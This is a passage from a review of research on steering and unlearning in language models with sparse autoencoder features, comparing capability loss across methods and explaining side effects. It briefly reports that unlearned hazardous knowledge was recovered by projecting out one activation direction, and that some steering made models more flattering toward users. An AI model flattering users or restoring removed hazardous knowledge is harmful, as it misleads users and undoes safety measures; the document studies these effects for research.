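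Fine-tuning does not guarantee that the knowledge is deleted either. Farrell and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Arditi and Chughtai, who recovered a significant fraction of the knowledge from an RMU model by projecting a single direction out of its activations. Users can't turn off an edit made with CRISP, but a low WMDP score doesn't show whether the knowledge would come back under a similar attack.

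### A low score can come from a broken model

Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, included controls that most of these experiments lack. They used LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, and adapted a method from *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) that uses SAE features to guide weight changes. At each of three layers, they chose the 64 features most associated with hazardous cybersecurity texts and fine-tuned the model to suppress their directions. As controls, they suppressed 64 randomly chosen SAE features and 64 random directions.

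| Directions suppressed | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Chosen SAE features | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Removing the features chosen for their association with cybersecurity lowered the WMDP score by 16.2 points. Removing random directions lowered it by 10.7 points and removing random SAE features lowered it by 12.8, so only about a fifth of the fall was specific to the chosen features. Removing the chosen features also lowered the MMLU score the most.

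Seo and Kim then asked the models to write answers to 100 cybersecurity prompts. The model with the chosen features suppressed returned nothing for 91 of them, and the one with random directions suppressed returned nothing for 90. The first model had almost stopped answering, even though its near-guessing score on WMDP had looked like successful unlearning. The MMLU score fell by only 4.3 points, too little to make the problem obvious. These results come from a strong setting on an unusual type of model. Weaker settings left more answers intact but removed much less.

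### When MMLU barely falls

A small MMLU loss is evidence of a precise edit only if the edit also had a large effect on its target. Zeroing the evolution feature was harmless because it did almost nothing. Clamping to −20 changed an answer without lowering the MMLU score, which is better evidence of precision.

Conditional edits almost always lower the overall MMLU score only slightly, mostly because few questions involve the topic that triggers them. Suppose 2% of the questions trigger an edit, and accuracy on those questions drops from 66% to 25%, which is what guessing would give. The overall score falls by only 0.8 points, so an experimenter might call the edit precise even though the model is left guessing whenever the edit acts.

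The share of MMLU questions on which the edit was active, and the model's accuracy on those questions alone, would help to tell these cases apart. If the edit was active on many ordinary questions and the answers remained correct, it was probably precise. If it was active on hardly any, the experimenter needs harmless questions closer to the target, such as the ordinary biology questions that Ashuach and colleagues used. The experimenter also needs the model's written answers about the subject, which can reveal damage such as the loss of fluency under CRISP.

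## Comparisons with prompts, fine-tuning and other steering methods

Instead of editing SAE features, a developer who wants a model to be funnier or to answer in German can ask for this in the prompt, fine-tune the model, or add some other vector to its activations. Prompting usually reduces capability much less than feature edits do. Other activation edits also reduce capability when they are large, so the damage does not seem to be specific to SAE features. It is harder to say whether SAE edits do more or less damage than those other edits, because few researchers adjust every method to have the same effect on the target behaviour before measuring the damage.

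### Auto Steer against a short prompt

Auto Steer is a tool that chooses features for the user. Goodfire built it because finding the right features and strengths is difficult in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B. The user supplies a short description, such as "be funny", and the tool takes four steps, which Sprejer and colleagues describe:

1. It generates examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not.
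2. It looks for SAE features that distinguish the two groups.
3. It optimises a target activation for each of those features.
4. It returns a short list of feature numbers and values, which the user applies to the model.

Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B with 14 target behaviours. Ten concerned style, such as being funny, concise or professional, and four concerned safety, such as being persuasive or misleading. Each model answered 171 MMLU questions, reasoning in writing first, under four conditions: no steering, a prompt asking for the behaviour, Auto Steer, and both together. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it showed the behaviour and how coherent it was.

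| Model and measure | Unsteered | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 70B, MMLU accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |

The abstract reports accuracy of 66% with prompting and 46% with Auto Steer for the small model, and 87% and 73% for the large one. Compared with the unsteered model, Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 17.8 points in the small model and 12.1 in the large one, or 46% and 20% of their respective margins above guessing. Answers without the required tag counted as errors, so these losses include unreadable answers as well as wrong ones.

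Prompting did not reduce accuracy, but it had little effect on behaviour. In the 70B model, asking for the behaviour raised the average rating by 0.02 points, while Auto Steer raised it by 0.48. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best overall balance, which is good advice for anyone who can't accept a loss of accuracy. But their prompts produced less of the behaviour than Auto Steer did, so the experiment doesn't show how a prompt forceful enough to match Auto Steer would affect accuracy.

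The loss of accuracy varied greatly with the target behaviour. Answers to exam questions are already professional, diplomatic and technical, so Auto Steer had little to add. The 8B model's accuracy stayed at about 61% when the target was concise, diplomatic or persuasive answers. It fell much further for emotional and creative behaviours, which were almost absent from the unsteered answers, reaching 33.3% for emotional answers and 32.2% for humorous ones. Surprisingly, the lowest score, 24.7%, was for answers meant to be "educational and accessible". The 70B model lost less accuracy on most targets but fell to 36.3% when steered to be motivational.

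Sprejer and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the edit rather than the behaviours, because requesting the same behaviours in a prompt did not lower accuracy. This argument is incomplete because the prompts produced weaker behaviour. The results from combining both methods support their conclusion better. In the 8B model, adding the request to Auto Steer raised the behaviour rating from 3.34 to 3.86 and accuracy by 6.6 points. If funny or emotional answers caused the errors, strengthening the behaviour should have led to more errors.

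### How far one product's result generalises

Sprejer and colleagues expect their findings to apply to similar techniques because Auto Steer follows a standard procedure, but they also warn in their limitations section against generalising too far from one method. The warning seems better founded than the expectation, mainly because they tested only the default strength.

Capability can fall steeply as strength increases, as it did when O'Brien and colleagues raised the clamp on a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini from 10 to 12. If capability falls as steeply near Auto Steer's default strength, a slightly weaker setting might keep most of the behaviour while losing much less capability. The default may also steer one model more strongly than the other, which Sprejer and colleagues suggest as a reason the 8B model lost more capability.

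The four conditions do not include an edit to randomly chosen features or a run with an unedited SAE, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the particular features Auto Steer chose. They may have been poor choices, because the tool selects features by how well they distinguish examples, and a feature that detects a behaviour does not necessarily produce it.

Testing other strengths may no longer be easy. According to a notice on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company deprecated its SAE demonstration interface and API in February 2026, the same month Sprejer and colleagues published their results. Their results are still useful as a description of what the product's users would have got by default, but they are weaker evidence about SAE features in general.

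### AxBench tunes each method separately

*AxBench*, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares many methods on the same task and lets each steering method choose its own strength. The task is to work a concept into answers to ordinary instructions without spoiling the answers. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A judging model gave every answer a 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

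score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. So a method can't make up for ruined answers by expressing the concept strongly, or for a missing concept by writing well.

For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported its score on the other five. The table gives average scores for some of the methods.

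| Method | What it changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Adds instructions that another language model wrote | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds a direction trained to produce the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Adds the decoder direction of the feature with the concept's label | 0.165 |
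| Linear probe | Adds a direction trained to detect the concept | 0.098 |

Fine-tuning all the weights scored 0.676, though Wu and colleagues could test it only on the 2B model, with 20 concepts. Prompting improved with model size, from about 0.7 in the 2B model to 1.07 in the 9B model. SAE features scored below 0.2 in both.

The lowest score above zero is 1, for an answer with three ratings of 1, so the SAE edits' average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5% of answers had no zero ratings. In at least five answers out of six, the edit either failed to introduce the concept or made the answer irrelevant or unreadable. The average doesn't distinguish between these failures, so it doesn't measure lost capability.

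Wu and colleagues also plotted the concept rating against the instruction rating at each strength, which better shows the loss of capability. Instruction ratings fell steadily for every steering method as the strength increased. Overall, SAE features scored higher than linear probes and three other methods that learn a direction from examples. A difference in means beat SAE features on only 58.7% of concepts, with ties counted as half a win.

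The comparison was not entirely fair to SAEs. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 examples, half of which contained the concept, while the SAE method relied on automatically generated feature labels. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to these labels, which often describe particular words rather than broader ideas. When they used the examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 (guessing gives 0.5), but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. This fits the earlier evidence that few features both detect a concept well and produce it. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used better selection and labels to bring SAE features close to the LoRA score, though still below prompting.

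*AxBench* does not include MMLU or a similar test, so its result for fine-tuning also provides little evidence about whether the model lost knowledge. Fine-tuning can have side effects too, as RMU did in some of the unlearning experiments.

### Comparing methods at the same size of edit

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared methods of making four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, mention one of ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess or San Francisco. The task should suit steering, because the 210 prompts were open-ended, like "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", and almost any topic could fit into a sensible answer. They counted an edit as successful if the topic word appeared within 30 tokens.

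Bhalla and colleagues measured each edit as a fraction of the activation's length to compare methods at the same edit size. SAE features, probes and ordinary steering vectors all needed much larger edits than the best method, the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. To steer the model, they raised the score for a word such as "coffee" and converted the result back into an activation.

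The success measure favours the logit lens because it directly promotes the word the experimenters look for. An SAE feature about coffee might lead to a sentence about beans or espresso, which would count as a failure. Bhalla and colleagues found that one of their own features, labelled as references to coffee, also represented beans, so it increased mentions of coffee only some of the time.

SAE edits had another disadvantage in this comparison because Bhalla and colleagues did not add the reconstruction error back, so the activation had already changed before they strengthened any feature. In one example, an SAE edit that introduced yoga into Gemma 2 2B's answer changed the activation by 90% of its length, and some of that change must be reconstruction error. A steering vector did the same with a 60% change, and ReFT-r1 with 30%.

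Bhalla and colleagues also plotted coherence against success rate, which shows how coherent each method's output is at the same success rate. Prompting gave the best combination of the two. The logit lens and the tuned lens, which adds a trained adjustment, reached success rates of about 50–60% with coherence still near that of unedited text. SAEs, probes and steering vectors did clearly worse. At the highest strengths, every editing method made the models' output repetitive.

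The coherence ratings came from Llama 3.1 8B and correlated well with human ratings (0.71 to 0.94). But while a 30-token text about a favourite holiday can show whether a model still writes sensibly, it doesn't test the model's knowledge of subjects like law or chemistry.

Prompting also did better on most tests with harder targets (religious speech, gendered language and French). With the SAE edit for religion, one model generated a question about whether the reader knew that the piano was "actually a Christian Muslim". The output was grammatical and mentioned religion, but it made no sense.

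### One anger feature that beat a steering vector

An early experiment at Google DeepMind favoured SAE features. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda started from an existing steering vector for GPT-2 XL, an older model not trained to follow instructions. The vector was the model's activations on the word "Anger" minus those on "Calm". Adding it made the model continue "I think you're" with insults.

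Conmy and Nanda ran the activation for "Anger" through an SAE with 131,072 features. The most active feature, which accounted for 16% of the total feature activation, clearly represented anger. They added only that feature's direction, at a range of strengths, and measured both the share of continuations that contained angry words and the model's loss on ordinary text. For a given rise in loss, the single feature produced angry words in a larger share of continuations than the original vector did.

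The likely reason is that the original vector contained much besides anger. The difference between two words also includes their other differences, such as spelling and frequency. These extra parts change the activation without making the text angrier, so removing them gives the same effect with less damage.

Conmy and Nanda had less success with their second example, a wedding vector made from the sentences "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Keeping only the features they could interpret made the vector notably worse. Subtracting some features from the negative sentence mattered a great deal, for reasons they could not explain. The SAE did help them clean up the original vector, which improved when they removed two features for the spaces that padded the shorter sentence.

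Conmy and Nanda compared their feature with a vector from a single pair of words, while the difference in means that beat SAE features in *AxBench* averaged over 72 examples with the concept and 72 without it. The two results are compatible, because averaging removes much of the irrelevant material and so reduces the advantage of a single SAE feature. The anger feature is good evidence that an SAE can find a cleaner direction than a crude method, but one success and one failure are too few to show how often it will.

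### Changing the language of an answer

Language is a convenient target for comparisons, because software can check whether an answer is in German. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, steered three base models towards five languages with one SAE feature at a time. They asked each model to translate an English sentence but did not name the target language, so the edit had to supply it. For comparison, they named the language in the prompt, or edited individual neurons associated with it. The averages for Llama 3.1 8B over the five languages are:

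| Method | Output in the target language | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.8% | 30.7 |
| SAE feature | 90.6% | 14.8 |
| Language neurons | 45.0% | 11.2 |

The SAE edit changed the language nearly as reliably as the prompt did, but halved the BLEU score, which measures how many of the output's words and short phrases also appear in a reference translation.

The steered models usually translated the sentence correctly and then failed to stop. One Spanish translation ended in a long string of "2.2.2.2". If 30 words of nonsense follow a correct 30-word translation, at most half of the output can match the reference. The BLEU scores therefore probably exaggerate the loss of translation ability, though running on with nonsense is still real damage.

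Steering looked better on a harder task. Llama 3.1 8B received a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language. Zwirner and colleagues used 100 questions for each language:

| Language and method | In the target language | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of those in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, prompt | 36% | 27% | 75% |
| German, SAE feature | 38% | 27% | 71% |
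| German, both | 84% | 60% | 71% |
| Spanish, prompt | 29% | 18% | 62% |
| Spanish, SAE feature | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| Spanish, both | 95% | 64% | 67% |
| Chinese, prompt | 20% | 13% | 65% |
| Chinese, SAE feature | 82% | 46% | 58% |
| Chinese, both | 96% | 55% | 57% |

The last column is the best measure of capability loss. Steering scores 4 to 7 points lower than prompting there, but these differences are too small to rely on. Only 20 of the prompted answers were in Chinese, so the prompted score of 65% means 13 correct answers, with a standard error of about 11 points. The model may also have switched to Chinese mainly on easier questions, which would raise the prompted score.

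The prompt was a weak baseline in this test. Zwirner and colleagues put the request for another language in brackets after the question and used base models, which probably follow such requests far less often than assistant models would. They also reported the best of three candidate features for each language but used only one prompt.

Combining the prompt and the feature is the most useful result here, because it had a far larger effect than either alone and did not clearly make the answers worse. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* similarly argues that feature steering "enhances rather than replaces prompting". The Auto Steer results only partly support this. Adding a prompt to Auto Steer made it less harmful in both models, but the combination still lowered MMLU by 11.2 points in the 8B model and 6.5 in the 70B model, compared with no steering.

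### Side effects of steering without SAEs

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), the current version of the *SteeringControl* benchmark, tests five methods that derive steering directions from contrasting examples. None uses an SAE, so the results can serve as a comparison for SAE edits but not as evidence about them. If ordinary steering vectors were harmless, the damage from SAE edits would have to come from something specific to SAEs.

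In one study, researchers steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse less, show less bias or make fewer false statements, then tested the models for changes in other behaviours. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or claiming human traits, got worse by as much as 76%. Steering to reduce false statements shifted one model's political answers 25% to the right and another's 28% to the left. Anthropic similarly found that steering a feature for gender bias awareness also changed age bias, so unintended changes in behaviour are common with both the study's steering methods and edits to sparse autoencoder features.

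However, the average side effect on reasoning tests stayed below 2%, far less than the losses Auto Steer caused on MMLU. At least part of the difference comes from how the settings were chosen. Siu and colleagues filtered out the most disruptive settings in advance, while Sprejer and colleagues used whatever strength the product supplied. Without that filter, side effects on other behaviours often more than doubled. One of the reasoning tests was GPQA, on which models this small may score too close to chance to drop much.

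Siu and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding an ordinary refusal vector made models refuse every request, harmful or not, though they did not test steering towards refusal themselves. Clamping two SAE refusal features in Phi-3 Mini had nearly the same result. Indiscriminate refusal is therefore a problem with steering towards refusal in general, not just with SAE features.

*YaPO* (2026) compares the two kinds of vector more directly. It describes a way to train steering vectors in an SAE's feature space and tests them against ordinary steering vectors for adapting a model's answers to particular cultures. MMLU scores stayed close to the unsteered baseline with every method. Edits built from SAE features can therefore leave MMLU scores nearly unchanged, but the results don't show which kind of vector would do more harm at higher strengths.

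### What each comparison holds equal

A fair comparison of how much these methods reduce capability would match their effects on the target and give each the same amount of tuning. None of these experiments does both and also tests capability broadly.

| Comparison | Held equal | Not held equal | Measure of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprejer and colleagues | Questions and requested behaviour | Effect on the target; one default strength, one short prompt | MMLU and coherence |
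| Wu and colleagues | Concepts, and the search for a strength | Effect on the target in the overall scores; examples to learn from | Instruction following and fluency |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Size of edit in one analysis, success rate in another | Reconstruction error, which only the SAE edits had to carry | Coherence |
| Zwirner and colleagues | Sentences and questions | Effect on the target; several features but one prompt | BLEU and correct answers |
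| Conmy and Nanda | Share of angry continuations | Quality of the vector used for comparison | Loss on ordinary text |

Developers need to know how much damage each method does when all achieve the same effect. Comparing edits of equal size is useful for studying how a model reacts to different directions, but it matters little to a developer. A method that needs an edit twice as large to make answers equally polite is still better if it does half as much harm. Wu and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues, and Conmy and Nanda all plotted damage in a way that allows comparison at equal effect. In *AxBench*, ReFT-r1 included the concept most strongly at any given instruction rating. Bhalla and colleagues found SAE features clearly worse than prompting, while Conmy and Nanda's anger feature did better than a steering vector. These experiments used different models and features, and the methods they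 compared against varied in quality, so they do not give a single ranking.

Tuning effort is harder to equalise because the methods need different kinds of work. A prompt takes a minute to write and is easy to revise. Steering with an SAE feature requires a trained SAE and a search for the right feature and strength. Fine-tuning requires examples and computing time, but no choice of strength afterwards. A team that spends a week on its own method and a minute on the prompt will tend to find that its method works better. Prompting will tend to do better when a team uses an SAE tool at its default setting.

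One more experiment could turn the data from Sprejer and colleagues into a fair comparison. For each behaviour, the experimenter would weaken the feature edit or strengthen the prompt until both reached the same behaviour rating on a set of practice questions. The experimenter would then compare MMLU accuracy on new questions, and include an ordinary steering vector and a set of random features tuned in the same way. Prompting would probably still do better for behaviours that a model can adopt on request. But where prompts fail, as they did with the base models that did not switch language, a feature edit could be worth some loss of capability.

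## Why a change to one feature damages unrelated abilities

Strengthening a philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini lowered its benchmark scores about as much as strengthening a refusal feature did, although few of the questions had anything to do with philosophy. There are five main explanations for damage of this kind. Several can be true at once, but each calls for a different test:

| Explanation | How it would lower a test score | How to test it |
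|---|---|---|
| The edit pushes activations outside their normal range | Later layers receive inputs unlike any from training and handle them badly | Push equally far in other directions, or correct the activation after the edit |
| The feature's direction overlaps with those of other features | Changing one feature also changes many others | Check whether features with more crowded directions have more side effects |
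| The feature does real work in unrelated tasks | Removing it takes away something those tasks need | Compare with removing other features that are equally active |
| The label describes where the feature fires, not what it causes | The edit changes something the experimenter did not intend | Compare predicted effects with measured ones |
| Several features share one concept | Each feature needs a very strong push to have any effect | Edit the features one at a time and together |

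### What a small push does to later features

Suppose an edit adds α d_i to the activation h, where d_i is the decoder direction of the edited feature and α is the steering strength. A feature j in a later layer has an activation φ_j(h), which depends on h through all the layers in between. For a small edit, that activation changes by approximately

Δφ_j ≈ α ∇φ_j(h) · d_i

The gradient ∇φ_j(h) measures how sensitive feature j is to small changes in h. If the edit direction d_i is perpendicular to this gradient, feature j does not change. Otherwise the change grows with the steering strength and with the overlap between the two directions. An edit therefore disturbs many later features when its direction overlaps with their gradients. The gradient also depends on h, so the same edit can disturb different features in different texts.

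This first-order account works only for small edits. A silent feature has zero gradient, so the account predicts no change in it, but a strong enough push can switch it on. Suppose 32,000 silent features each read a random direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and each starts to fire if its input rises by 5. Two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 0.022, so a push of strength 50 moves a typical input by only 1.1 and switches on none of the features. A push of 100 switches on about 380, and a push of 200 about 4,100. Real features are not random, but a threshold effect like this could be one reason benchmark scores hold steady over a range of strengths and then collapse.

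Guo and colleagues tested how far the gradient approximation holds for the probability of a correct answer. When they shifted a feature by its maximum observed activation, the gradient correctly predicted whether that probability would rise or fall for nearly every feature. At five times the maximum, the measured change differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Many of the edits that severely lowered benchmark scores were probably in this range, where the approximation is unreliable.

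### Predicting side effects before the edit

If the first-order account is right, a feature's side effects should be predictable without steering it. Evan Duan tested this in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, using 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's decoder direction, at a strength of 1, to the last token of short Wikipedia passages. To measure how far the side effects spread, Duan used a second SAE, one to four layers later, and counted how many other features changed by more than 0.05. Duan also measured consistency, or how similar the change in the model's output was across passages.

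The predictors came from the feature alone, before any steering. They included how close its decoder direction is to other features' directions (crowding), how often it fires together with other features, and how strongly its direction would change the output scores if no later layers intervened. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect prediction of the order and 0 means no prediction. The last two columns are for spread.

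| Model | Best single predictor | Correlation | Geometry only | All predictors except activation strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Crowding, for spread | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | Direct effect on output, for spread | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Length of encoder weights, for consistency | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct effect on output, for spread | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

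Side effects were partly predictable in every model, but the best predictor differed. Geometry alone predicted them nearly as well as all the predictors together in GPT-2, but was almost useless in Pythia. Overlap between feature directions can explain some of the spread of side effects, but not in every model.

Duan then ranked features that had not been used to develop the prediction and, on new passages, steered those predicted to be cleanest and messiest. Relative to the size of their effect on the output, the predicted-clean features disturbed 26% fewer later features than the predicted-messy ones in Llama, 13% fewer in GPT-2 and only 4% fewer in Gemma. Pythia showed no reliable difference on this measure, although the predicted-clean features had more consistent effects.

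These edits were much milder than the ones that damage benchmark scores. In Llama, the change to the output scores had a total length of about 12.8 across some 128,000 possible tokens, or about 0.04 per token. A change in a later feature also doesn't necessarily change any answer. Duan multiplied every decoder direction by the same strength, so features with longer directions received larger edits. Those lengths vary in Llama, so some of the correlation with spread there may only reflect the size of the edit.

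In theory, geometry alone should predict damage poorly. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) argues that overlap does harm only in combination with how features are used, and tests the idea on SAEs for Pythia-160M. Two features that never fire on the same text can overlap a great deal without interfering. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, adds that a frequent feature collides with many more examples than a rare one, so the same overlap does more harm. Both points suggest that clamping a rare feature so that it fires on every token can make previously harmless overlaps harmful, because the feature then fires alongside features it almost never meets in ordinary text.

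### Is leaving the normal range enough to cause damage?

During training, later layers learn to process the activations that real text produces, and they may process other activations badly. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model on this idea in *Why Steering Works*. They compared steering vectors with two kinds of weight change in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using pairs of answers in which one expressed a concept and the other its opposite. They used the total probability of the two answers to measure whether the language model still responded sensibly, whichever side it took. For every method, this total was highest when the strength of the change was near zero, and it fell as the strength moved away from zero in either direction.

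Xu and colleagues assume that the fall comes from activations leaving their normal range, and their equation fits the measured curves closely. But the equation uses steering strength instead of a measured distance from that range, so any cause of damage that grows smoothly with strength could produce a similar fit. Their results are better evidence that the problem is not specific to SAEs, since fine-tuned weights behaved the same way.

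A more direct test is to make the activations realistic again after the edit. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a model trained to generate realistic activations for Llama 8B. The experimenters used it to correct activations after strengthening SAE features. At similar fluency, the corrected edits produced text that matched the features' labels better. Unrealistic activations therefore probably caused part of the problem, since the correction should not have helped if the features had simply been the wrong ones for their labels. The experiment measured fluency and fit to the label, so it doesn't show whether the correction would restore lost benchmark points.

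Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether the size of a push is enough to explain the damage. They suppressed three features in Qwen3-1.7B, related to the philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. The prompts included unrelated tasks such as writing a recipe for tomato soup and changing a tyre. They chose strengths at which three kinds of edit changed the activation's length and direction almost equally, then counted outputs filled with meaningless placeholder codes:

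| Edit | Outputs with placeholder codes | Variety of vocabulary, unedited = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three features at −500 | 7 of 72 | 0.56 |
| Philosophy feature alone at −1000 | 1 of 90 | 0.65 |
| Random directions at −1000 | 6 of 2,400 | 0.65 |

With all three features suppressed, one soup recipe began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and listed codes instead of quantities. Random pushes almost never garbled the output like this. In Gemma 2 2B, strengthening three features together ruined 58.3% of the outputs on unrelated tasks, compared with 1.7% for random pushes of the same size.

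These results rule out the simplest version of the out-of-range explanation, in which only the distance from the normal range matters. A random push arguably moves activations further outside that range than a push along features does, because much of it goes into dimensions that real activations barely use, yet it did less harm. The explanation could still hold if some ways of leaving the range are worse than others, but then much of the damage must depend on the direction of the push.

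The random pushes also reduced the variety of the vocabulary by about a third, as much as suppressing the philosophy feature did. All of these edits were very large. At the tokens the model was generating, a push of 1,000 was longer than the activation itself, while Anthropic kept its edits to Claude Mythos Preview to about a tenth of the activation's length. The comparison may not hold for edits that small.

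### Features that other tasks depend on

The cleanest way to test whether a model relies on a feature for a task is to ablate it. Hoang and colleagues looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that fire on nearly every example of a task, whatever its wording. They used four tasks in which the model must infer a pattern from the prompt, and three SAEs of different designs. For each pair of task and SAE, they removed 4 to 78 features at the last token and restored the reconstruction error.

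As controls, they removed 20 random sets of other features, each the same size as the chosen set and similarly active. They used only questions that the unedited model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The table gives accuracy after removing the chosen features, followed by average accuracy after removing the random sets. The Matryoshka SAE is a variant of the TopK SAE that nests smaller SAEs inside a larger one.

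| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed a sequence earlier | 95.7% / 98.3% | 65.1% / 95.7% | 64.3% / 95.8% |
| Give the label that the prompt ties to certain words | 76.5% / 93.4% | 18.4% / 93.6% | 19.9% / 94.7% |
| Complete a rule about invented categories | 71.3% / 94.4% | 47.1% / 95.7% | 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Translate a word | 89.9% / 98.7% | 72.9% / 98.2% | 66.0% / 97.5% |

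Removing the chosen features did more damage than removing equally active random features in all 12 combinations. In the TopK SAE, removing nine chosen features out of about 65,000 cut accuracy on the labelling task to 18.4%, while removing random ones lowered it by 6.4 points on average. The small losses from removing random features indicate how much damage to expect from removing any active features.

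Some of the chosen features served more than one task. In the TopK SAE, four of the five features for copying were also among the nine for labelling. Removing these four to stop a model from copying text would therefore probably also damage its ability to match words with labels. Hoang and colleagues tested each set only on its own task, so they did not measure this side effect directly. None of the chosen features was among those that carry facts about which country a city is in.

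Their result suggests how an edit could lower scores in all 57 MMLU subjects at once. If an edit disturbs features used to infer from the worked examples that the answer should be a letter, accuracy could fall in every subject even if the model's knowledge of those subjects is intact. This is a guess, because Hoang and colleagues did not run MMLU.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found similar evidence when they suppressed five more sets of three features, each to the same degree. These features were active on the everyday tasks but unrelated to philosophy or AI. None of the sets produced the placeholder codes, so the original three features were unusual in how they broke the text. But suppressing the new sets did more damage by the standard check for broken text. Between 8.3% and 54.2% of their outputs failed it, compared with 4.2% for the original three.

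Features tied to conversation formatting may be another case. *Breaking the Block* (2025) reports that strengthening features that respond to special formatting tokens noticeably changed the quality of a model's answers and its reasoning. The label of such a feature would not suggest that it affects reasoning.

### Why firing does not predict the effect

Guo and colleagues worked out why the texts on which a feature fires are such a poor guide to what editing it will do. Let P be the change in the output that one would predict from how the feature and the output vary together across ordinary prompts. Let A be the average first-order effect of the actual edit. The gap between them has exactly three parts:

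P − A = s + c − e

- **Curvature, s.** A straight line fitted across prompts can have a different slope from the model's sensitivity at each individual prompt.
- **Omitted variables, c.** In ordinary text, other parts of the activation change along with the feature, but the edit leaves them alone. An edit can also act at tokens that the prediction ignored.
- **Varying edits, e.** Ablation removes more where the feature is more active. If the output is also more sensitive there, an average edit multiplied by an average sensitivity gives the wrong answer.

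Suppose two numbers in the activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first number then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect on the output.

In four models, the actual effect of steering a feature was typically only 3–5% of what the association implied. The curvature and omitted-variable terms were each about as large as the predicted effect. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of ablations had an effect that the prediction missed completely, nearly always because the feature never fired at the last token, the only token the prediction covered. These experiments measured the probability of the right answer on short factual, language and arithmetic tasks. They show why researchers so often edit the wrong feature, and why a feature that seems irrelevant to a task can still affect it.

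Tiwari and colleagues found a similar gap with a different method. They started from a probe, a simple classifier that could tell true statements from false ones by reading the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They ranked SAE features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings. They then removed sets of 16 features:

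| Features removed | Share of the activation's length removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 5.7% | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 13.9% | 6.1% |

The larger edit changed half as many answers, which is further evidence that an edit's size does not determine its effect. Removing 16 random features changed under 1% of answers, but that control is weak because Tiwari and colleagues did not match the random features for activity.

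Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested Anthropic's claims about interpretable features on Llama 3.1 8B. One coffee feature behaved as its label suggests in English, German and Japanese. Another, in a late layer, responded instead to the letters "coff". When they suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". Suppressing a feature supposedly about exposure to hazards also suppressed the word "exposure" in a text about photography.

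They also found features that are active on almost all text, including one with a label about climate change that was active on 96.67% of tokens. Ablating it would change how the model processes nearly every token, including those in an exam question about law, so the edit would be much broader than someone who trusted the label would expect.

The effect of steering strength was just as hard to interpret. Slightly strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and strengthening it further changed the answer to tennis. A feature for coffee and health made the model name coffee at a strength of 5, name tea at 6, and produce faulty grammar at 8. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that these are selected examples with short outputs, so the examples show that such failures are easy to find but not how common they are.

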